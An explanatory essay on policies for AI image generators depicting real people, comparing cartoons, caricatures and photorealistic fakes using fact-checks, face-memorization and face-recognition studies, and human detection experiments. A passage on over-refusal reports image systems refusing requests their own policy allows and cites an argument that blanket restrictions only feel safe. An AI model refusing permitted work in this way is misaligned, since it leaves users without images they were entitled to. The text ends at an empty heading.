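# How image generators should handle stylized and photorealistic pictures of real people

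## What people ask for and what is at stake

Image generators are AI systems that produce pictures from written requests. People use them every day to make pictures of themselves, their families, politicians, actors and athletes. The results range from rough cartoons to images that most viewers would take for photographs. The companies that run the generators have to decide which pictures to produce, and lawmakers have begun to set limits too. Much of the disagreement concerns style, because a cartoon and a fake photograph of the same person can have quite different effects once they circulate.

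In August 2024, someone posted an old photograph of Donald Trump on Threads as proof that he had slept through a NATO meeting in 2017. O'Rourke (2024) pointed out in *You can sleep on this claim that former President Donald Trump dozed* that the photograph was genuine but that, according to its official caption, Trump was looking down. Suppose the same user had wanted something more convincing and had asked an image generator for three pictures of Trump asleep at the summit table: a press photograph, an oil painting and a newspaper cartoon.

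All three pictures portray the same man as someone who dozes on the job, and anyone who follows the news would recognize him in each. But viewers draw different conclusions about what really happened. They take the press photograph, with its hard flash and a blurred delegate at the edge of the frame, as evidence that he fell asleep in front of a camera. They can tell from the brushstrokes that somebody composed the oil painting, though they may still wonder whether it commemorates a real event. The cartoon may well be the cruelest of the three, but viewers are unlikely to mistake it for a record of a real event, because it doubles the size of his hair and puts a string of Zs over the table.

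People who want to refute a photorealistic picture have to examine it as evidence, which they wouldn't do with a cartoon. On July 5, 2026, an account on X posted a picture of Trump with his head back and his mouth open, supposedly asleep during the Fourth of July fireworks in Washington. For *NO EVIDENCE Photo Of Donald Trump Sleeping With His Mouth Open*, Payne (2026) ran a reverse image search and found dozens of copies on social media but none from the press corps. He also checked more than 30 agency photographs of the president and his family at the event and found no match. The only clue in the picture itself was skin that looked too smooth, so he concluded only that there was no evidence the picture was real.

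Satirists also use photorealism. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Video, Screenshot Show Trump Asleep At White House Correspondents' Dinner*, traced another depiction of Trump asleep to a satire account. The account had apparently altered real footage to absurd effect and posted it on YouTube with a "Made with AI" notice. Stills from the video also circulated, and anyone can copy a still without the notice.

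A person's *likeness* in a picture is the set of features that let viewers recognize them. A *stylized depiction* shows a real person in a visibly non-photographic style, such as a cartoon or a painting. A *caricature* exaggerates a person's distinctive features while keeping the person recognizable. A *photorealistic* picture looks like a photograph, whether or not it deceives anyone. A *deepfake* is a synthetic picture, video or recording of a real person that viewers could take as authentic. By this definition, a photorealistic picture of a senator riding a dinosaur is not a deepfake, although statutes define the term in different ways.

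### How a real person gets into a request

An image generator uses a text-to-image model to turn words into a picture. Engineers train the model on very large numbers of captioned pictures, from which it learns which visual patterns go with which words. Many of these models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the request, until a picture remains. Others build the picture part by part, predicting each new part from those already there. OpenAI used diffusion in DALL·E 3 and prediction in the later GPT Image 1, according to *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*. With either design, the model composes a new picture instead of looking one up, so it can show a president asleep in a room where he never slept.

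*A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) examined large logs of prompts, the written requests users enter, from several popular systems. It found that prompts typically contain words for the subject, the form and the intent. In the summit example, only the words for the form change, and a system can easily read and alter those. Stated intent is less reliable, because a person who means to deceive can leave it out or lie about it.

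Users can request a picture of a real person by giving a name, uploading a photograph, or writing a description that fits nobody else. A name works when the training data included many pictures of that person labeled with the name, so in practice this method works better for famous people. Names are also the easiest of the three to police, because a company can check prompts against a list of names.

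A user can upload a photograph as a *reference image*, which the model uses to make the output show the person in it. This works for a neighbor or a classmate as well as for a head of state, and the system may be unable to tell who the person is or whether the uploader is that person. Companies have worked hard to improve the likeness. In Google's *4 tips for using Nano Banana to create amazing images*, a guide to the image editor the company released in August 2025, product manager David Sharon described earlier results as "your AI distant cousin" and said the new ones look like the user. A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertised more recognizable subjects when the model places someone from a reference photo in new settings and visual styles. These are the companies' own descriptions of their products, but they make clear that the companies want people to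 be recognizable in cartoons as well as photographs.

Descriptions of people are harder to catch than names, because a filter that searches for names would let them through. "The forty-fourth president of the United States," for example, identifies one man without naming him. *Position: Towards Implicit Prompt For Text-To-Image Models* (2024) measured how often six models produced the right celebrity from prompts that only hinted at one. The celebrities included politicians, athletes and scientists.

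Sometimes people link a picture to real individuals only after it has left the generator. In August 2025, social media users shared an AI-made picture of people waiting in a White House corridor, supposedly European leaders outside Trump's office. Posts identified the people sitting beside the man at the front as other leaders at the Washington talks. Euronews (2025) found that none of those figures looked like anyone who attended, and that the picture had appeared online a day before the meeting. Because the people who wrote the posts supplied most of the identities, a company that screened the picture for known faces would have found little.

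### What people make with these systems

OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) reports that more than 130 million users made over 700 million images in the first week after image generation came to ChatGPT in March 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than 3 billion images a week, including those generated through outside developers' products. 9to5Google (2025) reported that users of Google's Nano Banana edited over 200 million images in little more than a week. NDTV quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that users in India alone had made more than a billion images with the version of ChatGPT's generator released in April 2026; anime portraits and professional headshots were among the popular uses there. None of these totals separates pictures of real people from flyers, product shots and landscapes, but the trends of the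 past two years suggest that the share showing real people is not small.

In 2025 people made pictures of themselves as boxed action figures. Digital Journal described toy versions of the footballer Lionel Messi and of Trump, whose figure came with a sign about tariffs, as well as figures that ordinary users had made from their own photos. The actor Brooke Shields posted a doll version of herself, with a miniature dog, to 2.5 million followers. In February 2026 the trend was caricatures. Users uploaded a photo and asked ChatGPT for "a caricature of me and my job" based on the information it already had about them, a prompt quoted in Citizen Digital's *ChatGPT's caricature trend takes over social media* (2026). The Spinoff's *There's some scary stuff lurking beneath your funny AI caricatures* (2026) reported that New Zealand's governing parties had joined in, and it complained that everyone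 came out with the same giant head and bulbous eyes. These were barely caricatures in the strict sense, because the model exaggerated everyone in the same way.

The September 2026 fashion for 1980s-style portraits matters more for the question of style. Open Magazine's *80s AI photo trend* reported that millions of people, including politicians, actors and cricketers, used ChatGPT and similar tools to show how they might have looked in the 1980s, in denim jackets and oversized sunglasses. OpenAI promoted the prompt in its launch announcement. The results imitated studio portraits and grainy film photographs, so they were photorealistic pictures of real people in scenes that never happened, yet they were essentially harmless. A company that allowed real people only in cartoon form would have refused them all.

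Many other uses are private. Breuer (2025), in *10 examples of Nano Banana, our new native image editing*, suggested a tea party with one's younger self. In *Content policy clarification*, on Google's developer forum, Julie described a French gift business where parents upload a photo of their child and receive a framed comic-book portrait of the child as a superhero. She had tested it on her own children, and all 24 requests went through. Someone replied that the plan generally complied with Google's policy, but that Google does not certify individual uses.

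Teachers and writers of history often want pictures of events that no camera recorded. They might ask for a comic strip of Napoleon on Saint Helena or a painted scene of Marie Curie at work for a school poster, both of which depict real people.

Political satire depends on recognizable faces and has long annoyed the people it depicts. Charles Philipon drew King Louis-Philippe of France as a pear in 1831, during a trial over press freedom, and people associated the king with the pear for the rest of his reign. Honoré Daumier served six months in prison for drawing the same king as the giant Gargantua. *The Meme Is the Message*, a study by Chang, Chen and colleagues of 239,526 Instagram images around the 2024 US presidential election, argues that the cost of producing visual material keeps many citizens out of political debate and that generative AI lowers it. Refusing to generate satire therefore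 most limits people who, unlike Philipon and Daumier, cannot draw it themselves.

When a system refuses a request that its own policy allows, researchers call it *over-refusal*. The loss to users is easy to overlook because nobody sees the pictures they did not get. OpenAI's head of model behavior made this argument in March 2025 in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay that defended the company's move away from blanket refusals. The essay argues that broad restrictions always feel safest to the people who write them, and that small moments of humor and connection should not have to be justified against hypothetical worst cases. It was defending a product launch, and its argument is weaker for pictures of other people than for pictures in general. A user who asks for a caricature of themselves both enjoys the picture and bears the risk, but if the picture shows a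 classmate, the classmate bears the risk. Still, the loss from over-refusal is real even though it is hard to see, and the self-portrait fashions show how many people a crude rule would affect.

### Harms, and four questions for a rule

Three kinds of harm recur. Deception occurs when viewers wrongly believe that a real person did something. Degradation covers humiliating pictures, above all *non-consensual intimate imagery* (sexual or nude pictures of a real person made or shared without that person's consent). Users of xAI's chatbot Grok made such pictures around the turn of 2026. Commercial appropriation occurs when a seller uses someone's face to promote or decorate a product without permission.

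Anyone who wants to prevent these harms and keep the ordinary uses has to determine who the picture shows, how realistic it is, what the person is doing in it, and who has agreed to it.

Most discussion of who is shown starts with the *public figure*, a person widely known through office, work or fame, though rules differ on who counts as one. Citizens have a strong claim to mock a president, but a fake photograph of a president can also mislead far more people than one of a private person. Private people attract less satire but have fewer ways to respond to a false picture, and children can neither respond nor consent.

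A picture's realism matters under any rule with a *realism threshold*, the point at which the rule starts to treat a picture as if it were a photograph. The action figures show how hard that point can be to place. A picture of a boxed Trump doll on a desk, with correct shadows and reflections on the plastic, shows a toy photorealistically but is also a stylized depiction of a man. Few viewers would conclude from it that Trump did anything. Yet a rule that measured only the photographic quality of the whole image would treat it like the picture of the sleeping president.

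A fake photograph of a real person can mislead even when it shows nothing shameful. On December 1, 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Of Mark Carney Refusing To Shake Hands With Vladimir Putin* reported on a picture of the Canadian prime minister and the Russian president, apparently at a summit, that somebody had made with OpenAI's tools. Refusing a handshake is neither obscene nor illegal. In September of that year, a Russian embassy had shared a picture of Putin taking a cheerful selfie with other leaders at the BRICS summit. Summers, in *Russian embassy's Putin selfie is an AI-generated fake*, established that the picture was made with AI and that two of those leaders had not attended. Both scenes would be unobjectionable as cartoons, but as photographs they are false reports about diplomacy. A system that screened only for nudity, violence and crime would allow them.

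Agreement is the hardest of the four to establish. Under an *opt-out* rule, a company may depict people until they object, and under an *opt-in* rule, it may not depict them until they agree. OpenAI chose an opt-out list for its March 2025 launch, partly so that its staff would not have to judge who was important enough to count as a public figure. Opting out suits people who know they are being depicted and have someone to file the objection. A reader who commented under *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* asked what the arrangement meant for "normal" figures. Opt-in protects ordinary people better, but applied to everyone it would have let Louis-Philippe block the caricatures of him as a pear. The dead cannot agree, and parents decide for their children, as in the French gift business, though the company there has only the customer's word that the child in the photo is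 theirs.

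## How models depict a particular person, and why a cartoon still identifies them

An image generator may have learned a particular person's face during training, so that a name is enough to reproduce it, or it may take the face from a photograph that the user supplies. Either way, the person often remains recognizable when the style changes, so a rule about cartoons cannot assume that a cartoon hides the person's identity.

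### Faces learned in training

When a user types a famous name, the model steers the picture toward the features that its training pictures of that person share. Researchers call this reproduction of a specific real face *identity memorization*. If a name is too rare in the training data, the model invents a face from whatever the name suggests about sex, age and ethnicity.

Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, looked for a way to tell memorized faces from invented ones without access to a model's training data or inner workings. They started with about 190,000 English Wikipedia entries on people and measured each person's fame by the logarithm of the page views. They sampled across all levels of fame and kept the 1,269 people for whom Wikipedia had a freely licensed photo with a detectable face. For each person, they also created a similar but fictitious name, such as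 "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster and "Idrus Elga" for Idris Elba. Each of four open models then generated four images for every name.

To compare the faces, the researchers used ArcFace, a common face-recognition model that turns each face into a list of 512 numbers called a *face embedding*. The cosine similarity between two embeddings is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. A genuine photo scores well below 1 against other photos of the same person, averaging 0.677 in *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026).

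The central measure in NAMESAKES is *reference similarity*, the average similarity between the generated faces and the person's real photo:

$$s_{\mathrm{gt}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\cdot e_{\mathrm{gt}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of generated pictures (four), $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th generated face and $e_{\mathrm{gt}}$ is the embedding of the real photo. The value is high when the model has memorized the face and low when it has invented one.

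People who want to know whether a model has learned their face may not want to upload a photo to find out, and no auditor has photos of everyone. Alper and colleagues therefore devised two probes that need only the generated pictures. *Dispersion* measures how much the faces generated for one name differ from one another:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2$$

where $\bar e$ is the average of the embeddings. Because each embedding has length 1, this equals $1-\lVert\bar e\rVert^2$. It is 0 if all four pictures show exactly the same face and 0.75 if the four embeddings have nothing in common. A memorized face should come out much the same every time. Fictitious names averaged 0.58 on one of the models, so even the invented faces for a single name resemble each other somewhat, presumably because the name suggests the same kind of person each time.

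*Centroid similarity* compares a name with all the other names in the set:

$$s_{\mathrm{cen}}=\max_{\hat e'\in\hat{\mathcal N}}\hat e\cdot\hat e'$$

where $\hat e$ is the average embedding for the name, rescaled to length 1, and $\hat{\mathcal N}$ holds the corresponding averages for the other names. Models tend to give generic faces to names they do not know, so an unknown name usually has a near twin somewhere in the set. Only one name should produce Idris Elba's face.

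Reference similarity was higher for more famous people, though the correlation was moderate (0.36 to 0.53, depending on the model). The table below gives the results for the two probes together. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in reference similarity that the probes explain. AUC is the chance that the probes rate a randomly chosen real name as more likely memorized than a randomly chosen fictitious one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

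| Model | $R^2$ | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half | AUC, less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

The SDXL models memorized more faces than the Flux models. For the actress Casey Wilson, both SDXL models scored above 0.37 in reference similarity and both Flux models scored below 0.07. Users have speculated that Flux's developers removed personal names from its training captions, but this is unconfirmed. Turbo and Schnell are faster versions that vary their pictures less, which makes dispersion a weaker signal. If a model draws similar faces on every attempt anyway, four matching pictures are weak evidence that it has memorized the person. Dispersion alone explained 55 percent of the variation on SDXL-Base but only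 14 percent on Flux1-Schnell. For the least famous tenth of the names, the probes did about as well as guessing on all four models, as one would expect if the models had memorized none of those people.

These are open models released in 2023 and 2024, and the results may not carry over to the generators behind ChatGPT or Gemini, although the probes would work on them. The sample also leans heavily toward white people and men. When raters compared real and generated faces for 100 of the celebrities, their scores correlated with reference similarity at 0.56 overall, 0.74 for white faces and 0.36 for Asian faces, so the measure is less trustworthy for some groups.

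The study shows that a picture does not necessarily resemble the person named in its prompt. Someone who types a little-known neighbor's name into SDXL will most likely get a picture of a stranger. A filter that refuses every personal name therefore blocks many pictures that depict nobody in particular, and a count of prompts that contain names overstates how many pictures show real people. The invented face can still do harm if somebody posts it under the neighbor's name to people who have never met her, as with the supposed European leaders in the White House corridor.

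### Faces taken from a photograph

Early methods for adding a new person to a model needed extra training for each person. *CaricHarmony* (Wang, Chen and Song, 2026) describes two such methods. Textual Inversion searches for a made-up word whose numerical representation stands for the person, and DreamBooth adjusts the model's own weights until a chosen identifier produces images of the person. With newer methods, developers train an extra component once, and it then accepts any face.

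IP-Adapter works this way. An *identity encoder*, which can be a general image encoder or a face-recognition model, reduces the reference image to a set of features. Two learned layers turn those features into keys $K_{\mathrm{id}}$ and values $V_{\mathrm{id}}$. At every step of removing noise, the model combines them with queries $Q$, one for each location in the unfinished picture:

$$O=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK_{\mathrm{id}}^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\mathrm{id}}$$

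where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The softmax converts the match between a location and each facial feature into a weight, and the model adds the weighted features to its internal representation of that location. The words of the request enter through a parallel channel of the same kind. PuLID, a later method, uses both types of encoder and takes more care not to disturb what the original model would have drawn.

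When a photograph supplies the face, that face need not have appeared in the training data, and a list of forbidden names is useless. *Concept erasure*, which changes a model's weights so that it can no longer produce a given subject, is probably useless too, because the photograph supplies the face again. Extra photographs improve the likeness. MYSTIQUE, a system Cheng and colleagues built for replacing faces in film, condenses a set of photos into 256 tokens (units of input) that a frozen image model processes alongside the scene. Using 24 photos instead of one raised its similarity score by 0.134.

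An editing system can also start from the whole photograph. *Training-Free Identity Preservation in Stylized Image Generation Using Diffusion Models* (Rezaei, Hajikazem and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first runs the diffusion process backward to find noise from which the model could rebuild the photo. The model then removes that noise while following instructions for a new style, and a correction at each step pulls the result back toward the original. The person stays recognizable because much of the original picture remains.

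Small faces lose the most likeness. With the existing method that Rezaei and colleagues set out to improve, comic-style faces scored 0.646 for similarity to the original when they filled more than a fifth of the image, but only 0.143 when they filled less than a tenth. Sharpening the small faces and restyling them at a larger size, together with the correction, raised their score to 0.38. Strong style words such as "comic art" also distorted features. Part of the drop in scores may come from the measurement, because the scores are produced by face-recognition software, which is itself less reliable on drawings.

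### Why people recognize caricatures

Psychologists studied how people recognize drawn faces long before image generators existed. Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987), in *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, used a program of Brennan's that drew a face with 37 lines based on 169 points. The program compared each point with its position in an average face and enlarged every difference by the same proportion. If $x$ is a point on the face and $n$ is the matching point on the average face, the point in the caricature is

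$$x' = n + (1+a)(x-n)$$

With $a=0.5$, a nose 10 percent longer than average becomes 15 percent longer than average. A negative $a$ makes the face more ordinary, and the result is called an *anticaricature*. People identified caricatures of familiar faces faster than accurate line drawings, and accurate drawings faster than anticaricatures.

The usual explanation is that people remember a face by how it differs from an average one, and a caricature exaggerates those differences. As further support, *Coding spatial variations in faces and simple shapes* cites findings that people remember unusual faces better than typical ones and that, in several studies, they recognized caricatures at least as well as accurate images.

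Later experiments support a weaker version of the claim. In *Facial Distinctiveness and the Power of Caricatures*, people named caricatures at least as accurately as undistorted images, both in line drawings and in photographs, but the benefit varied from face to face and was no greater for distinctive faces. Benson and Perrett (1991), in *Perception and recognition of photographic quality facial caricatures*, had already extended Brennan's method to photographs of seven famous people, enlarging differences from the average face by up to 48 percent.

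However, the advantage of caricature often disappears with photographs of familiar people. *Effects of Caricaturing in Shape or Color on Familiarity Decisions* reports that exaggerating shape or color did not help with familiar faces, although exaggerating shape did help with unfamiliar ones. A thesis, *The Caricaturing and Prototype Effect on Famous Face Identification*, tested exaggerations of 30 and 60 percent and found that people did not consider them better likenesses than the plain photographs.

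These results are consistent if exaggeration helps mainly when a face is hard to make out and adds little to a clear photograph of a familiar person. Simple line drawings are hard to make out, and people need around four seconds to recognize one even when it is a caricature, according to *The effect of caricaturing on the esthetic appeal of familiar faces*. *Improving face identity perception in age-related macular degeneration via caricaturing* found that exaggeration helped people with mild vision loss tell faces apart.

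The evidence is mixed for the popular idea that a good caricature looks more like the person than the person does. But the studies largely agree that moderate exaggeration does not stop people from recognizing someone they know, and a rule about likeness needs only this much weaker claim. The exaggerations studied were mild compared with Philipon's pear, which probably came to identify Louis-Philippe more by convention than by his features.

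People also use shading and coloring to recognize faces. *Enhancing socio-emotional communication and quality of life in young cochlear implant recipients*, a review that covers caricature research, reports that people are extremely poor at recognizing familiar faces from shape alone, and that exaggerating shading and coloring helps more than exaggerating shape. An AI cartoon usually keeps hair color, skin tone and some shading, which Brennan's line drawings lacked, so it is probably easier to recognize than they were.

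### How well AI stylization preserves a face

Developers who restyle portraits want the person to remain recognizable, and several have tested this with viewers. In *Exemplar-Based 3D Portrait Stylization* (2021), 29 participants were shown stylized heads and tried to pick the source photo from five options, which included similar-looking alternatives. They chose correctly 86.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing.

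In *GenEAva*, Yu, Mallick and colleagues (2025) reported an even higher figure. They turned realistic generated faces into cartoon avatars and showed 945 pairs to crowd workers, with nine workers assigned to each task. Asked "Does the avatar represent the identity of the realistic face on the left?", the workers approved 93 percent. But they had already been told that the avatar was a version of the same face, and they had no other faces to choose from. The faces were also synthetic, so no worker could have known them beforehand. The result shows that viewers accept such a cartoon as a fair rendering of a face, but it is weaker evidence on whether they could identify the person without help.

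In *StyleID*, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026) restyled portraits with three tools (IP-Adapter, InstantID and InfiniteYou) in ten styles, from watercolor to anime, at seven strengths. One group of participants judged whether a photo and a stylized picture showed the same person, and another chose which of two stylized pictures matched a photo. Recognition fell as the style grew stronger, steeply with IP-Adapter and more gradually with the other two tools. It also differed between styles at the same strength, so no single strength marks the point at which a person stops being identifiable. When participants chose correctly only 70 percent of the time, they could often have been relying on coarse cues such as gender, so the researchers trained their own software mostly on pictures with accuracy above 90 percent.

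Caricature is the style in which a person's likeness is hardest to preserve. When Wang and colleagues gave a model both a face to preserve and a sketch with exaggerated features, it tended to produce either a bland portrait or an unrecognizable distortion. They addressed this by running one process for the face and another for the sketch, and using both to guide the final picture. Sixteen volunteers rated the results an average of 6.83 out of 10 for identity, a good but far from perfect likeness.

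Most of these participants were matching strangers' faces. People can recognize a face they know even when the picture's look changes a lot, so the figures may understate how easily friends and classmates would recognize someone in an AI cartoon.

### Why face-recognition software struggles with drawings

A company cannot ask a panel of people about every picture, so it may turn to face recognition. Meta, for example, has reported comparing faces in suspected celebrity scam ads with public figures' profile pictures (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *AIFR*). Such software counts two faces as a match when the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold, which engineers normally set using photographs. A drawing changes textures, colors and proportions at once, so the similarity can drop sharply even though people still recognize the person.

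Yun and colleagues measured this on pairs that their participants had judged correctly. At a setting that lets through one false match in a hundred, ArcFace found 76 percent of the true matches. On pictures from two other stylization tools, it found only 37 percent. With artists' sketches and a common threshold of 0.4, it was right in 53 percent of cases, which is close to chance. Its AUC on the same sketches was 0.94, meaning it still ranked most true pairs above false ones, but nearly all the scores fell below the threshold, so it classified almost every pair as different people. A lower threshold would recover many matches, but the right value changes with the style and the tool, and a threshold low enough for sketches could produce false matches among photographs.

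In Dai and colleagues' tests, too, picking the right person from a group was easier than confirming that two pictures showed the same person. ArcFace picked the right person from a gallery of 50 for 94.9 percent of anime portraits made with InstantID. At a threshold set to admit one false match in 10,000, it accepted only 75.5 percent of the true matches. For portraits from three other generators, the figures fell to 78.7 and 52.3 percent.

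Both teams built tools that outperformed ArcFace on their own tests. StyleID, trained on about 224,000 stylized images, found 90 percent of the true matches in one comparison, against ArcFace's 76 percent, and 74 percent in another, against ArcFace's 37. Dai and colleagues instead added a small correction module to ArcFace, which raised the share of true matches accepted at their strict threshold from 75.5 to 92.5 percent, and from 52.3 to 60.2 percent for the other generators. When they tested StyleID at that threshold, it accepted only 37.5 percent of true matches, half as many as plain ArcFace, although it still ranked faces well. Neither tool looks ready to be used to decide, across all styles, whether a drawing shows a given person.

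Embeddings can mislead even with photorealistic pictures. Cheng and colleagues compared MYSTIQUE with InSwapper, an older face-swapping program. InSwapper's results scored 0.715 for similarity to the target person, higher than a genuine photo of that person, yet raters found MYSTIQUE's results more like the target in 98 percent of the trials. InSwapper had kept most of the jawline of the person whose face it replaced, which barely affected the similarity score. The raters agreed with each other only modestly, so human judgment is an imperfect standard too.

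Some researchers now train similarity measures on human judgments. Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) report in *AlignFace* that theirs matches people's judgments significantly better than existing measures do. This may not hold for cartoons. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) found that a model that predicts human judgments well on one kind of face image doesn't necessarily do so on another. ArcFace remains a standard measure of identity, and *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026), a benchmark for pictures made from reference photos, uses it as its primary one.

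### Style and identifiability as separate quantities

A rule has to treat a picture's style separately from how identifiable the person in it is. Given an obscure name, SDXL can produce a convincing photograph of a person who doesn't exist, while all of a real woman's friends may recognize her in an anime portrait made from a single snapshot. A strong enough style eventually destroys the likeness, but the point where that happens depends on the tool, the style and the size of the face.

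A recognizable cartoon of a person violates a policy that bars any depiction of them, but not one that bars only fake photographs. Under the second policy, a high face-match score is no reason to block the cartoon. A low score doesn't show that a drawing is anonymous under either policy, because face-matching software misses many likenesses that people see.

Whether a cartoon identifies someone also depends on who sees it. Millions of people can recognize a president in a cartoon, while perhaps thirty can recognize a particular schoolchild. Those thirty may be the only viewers who matter to her, and no company has her in a gallery of public figures.

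## When a picture passes for a photograph

Even when everyone recognizes the person in a picture, a rule may depend on whether the picture passes for a photograph. Rule makers can define this realism threshold in at least three ways. Under an *appearance threshold*, a picture counts as photographic if it looks like a photograph. Under a *belief threshold*, it counts if a reasonable viewer would think it was authentic. Under a *presentation threshold*, it counts if someone presents it as a record of an event, whatever it looks like.

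The choice among the three thresholds matters for less ordinary pictures, but often it makes no difference. For example, a fake press photograph of Trump asleep at a summit meets all three once somebody posts it as news, and the cartoon with the Zs over the table meets none.

| Generated picture of a real person | Looks like a photograph? | Would a reasonable viewer take it as authentic? | Does somebody present it as a record? |
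|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic painting | Yes, at least on a screen | Often, unless a frame or caption gives it away | Not usually |
| 3D render | Nearly | Depends on the viewer and the screen | Not usually |
| Film still | Yes | As a frame from a film, but not as a real event | Only of a film |
| Courtroom sketch | No | Yes, as a sketch of a real hearing | Yes |
| Absurd scene in photographic style | Yes | Only if it could have happened | Sometimes, once copies lose their context |

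Photorealist painters copy photographs so closely that, on a phone screen, their paintings are hard to tell from the originals. Suppose a user asks an image generator for a photorealist painting of a senator taking an envelope of cash. People who see only the image won't know that the user asked for a painting, so a company that allowed the request because it included the word "painting" would let through something close to a fake photograph.

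3D renders, such as video game characters, are borderline even when judged only by appearance. The skin is often too smooth for a photograph, as in the picture of Trump asleep at the fireworks. Someone who plays a lot of games may spot a render at once on a large monitor, while someone scrolling past a thumbnail may not.

Film stills show that "authentic" is ambiguous. A still from a political thriller is a real photograph of an actor, but nobody takes it as evidence that terrorists kidnapped the president. A generated still can mislead viewers even when they recognize the scene as fiction, because they may believe that the actor agreed to play the part.

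Courtroom sketches look nothing like photographs, but people trust them because newspapers publish them as records of hearings where cameras were not allowed. A generated pastel of a celebrity in the dock could start a rumor about an arrest, and a rule based on whether a picture looks like a photograph would not cover it.

Absurdity keeps a picture from fooling viewers only if they know the scene is impossible, as with a senator riding a dinosaur. A pope in a fashionable coat is surprising but possible, and in 2023 a picture of Pope Francis in a puffy coat went viral. A construction worker named Pablo Xavier had made it with the image generator Midjourney. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (2025) described it as absurd but wildly convincing, down to the reflection of the pope's glasses on his cheek.

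Whether a picture counts as a record often depends on context, such as its caption and where it appears. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people come to treat generated images as evidence, mentions that Google withdrew an image-generation tool from Google Earth in 2026 after misleading reconstructions from it spread. People expect a map service to show what is really there. Unlike a rule about generated pictures, a presentation threshold could also cover a genuine photograph with a false caption, such as the 2017 one of Trump at the NATO meeting.

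### How well people tell generated pictures from photographs

Researchers test whether people mistake generated pictures for photographs by mixing the two and asking which are which. Many early studies used faces of people who do not exist. Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nightingale and Farid, whose participants performed near chance on such faces and rated them as more trustworthy than real ones. People did better with more varied pictures. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study in which 50,444 participants correctly identified 76 percent of the generated pictures and 74 percent of the genuine ones. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analyzes an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people were right 62 percent of the time. Newer models have replaced most of the generators used in these studies.

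A fake photograph of a famous person has to look like both a photograph and that person, so fans might notice small mistakes. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, tested this with pictures that ChatGPT made using OpenAI's DALL·E. The researchers uploaded a real photograph of each of 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors, and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose. They left out the names because ChatGPT refused requests for named celebrities. It still refused some requests, apparently because it recognized the person, as with Tom Hanks, and the researchers replaced those celebrities with others. They then adjusted color, brightness and blur to match the real photographs, and cropped the pictures to the head and neck.

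The researchers ran four online experiments, the first with pictures of fictional people and the other three with pictures of the celebrities. No participant saw both the genuine and the generated version of the same picture. The last two columns of the table are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| What participants judged | Participants | Overall accuracy (chance level) | Correct when everything was real | Correct when a picture was generated |
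|---|---|---|---|---|
| One face of an unknown or fictional person | 110 | 43% (50%) | 62% | 20% |
| One face of a named celebrity | 115 | 52% (50%) | 70% | 32% |
| The same, between two photos labeled as real | 127 | 58% (50%) | 62% | 56% |
| Three unlabeled pictures of a celebrity, at most one generated | 120 | 41% (25%) | 49% | 26% |

Participants tended to answer "real photo," and they accepted most of the generated pictures of celebrities when they had nothing to compare them with. Knowing the celebrity's face well did not help them catch fakes. On a familiarity scale from 1 to 7, estimated accuracy on real photographs rose from 59 percent for the least familiar faces to 79 percent for the most familiar, while accuracy on generated pictures fell slightly, from 34 to 29 percent. People who knew a face well were more likely to accept any picture of it as real, perhaps because they had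 already seen it vary so much.

Showing participants two photographs labeled as real raised their detection of generated celebrity pictures from 32 to 56 percent. Without the labels, they picked out the generated picture among the three about as often as they would have by guessing. A suspicious viewer who searches online for more pictures of the person has much the same problem, because the results may not be genuine either. Wu and colleagues note that Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images and can keep five characters consistent, so a single user can produce a set of pictures that seem to confirm one another.

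*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reported much higher accuracy. The 1,664 participants in its web experiment, which ran from August 2025 to January 2026, each judged 20 portraits of strangers and were right 85.2 percent of the time on average. The portraits came from a pool of 70 real photographs and 140 pictures generated in July 2025, half by ChatGPT-4o and half by Google's Imagen 3.

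Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. Two thirds of the pictures in Kim and Kim's pool were generated, so if the trials reflected that mix, someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67 percent. Their participants also had four practice trials with feedback. The look of the pictures may have mattered most. Many of Kim and Kim's participants looked at texture or for a painting-like appearance, and on phones, using those cues was associated with accuracy 4.0 and 2.4 percentage points higher, respectively. Kramer and colleagues had used a free photo editor to even out color, brightness and blur, which may have removed some of the same clues. Anyone who wants to deceive people could do the same.

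Results also depend on which pictures the researchers choose. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used 120 deliberately difficult cases, with the generated images made in Midjourney, and its 165 users averaged only 54 percent accuracy. A random sample of Midjourney's output would probably have been easier, but people who want to deceive also select their pictures. They can easily make many versions, keep the best one and ask the model to repair its flaws.

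The celebrity experiments are the more relevant evidence for a rule about real people. They suggest that a company should assume viewers will take a photorealistic portrait of a well-known person for a photograph unless something in the scene reveals that it isn't one. Kim and Kim's figures are a reason not to call such pictures undetectable, but even if viewers are 85 percent accurate, a picture that reaches a million people would fool many of them.

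### How the threshold moves

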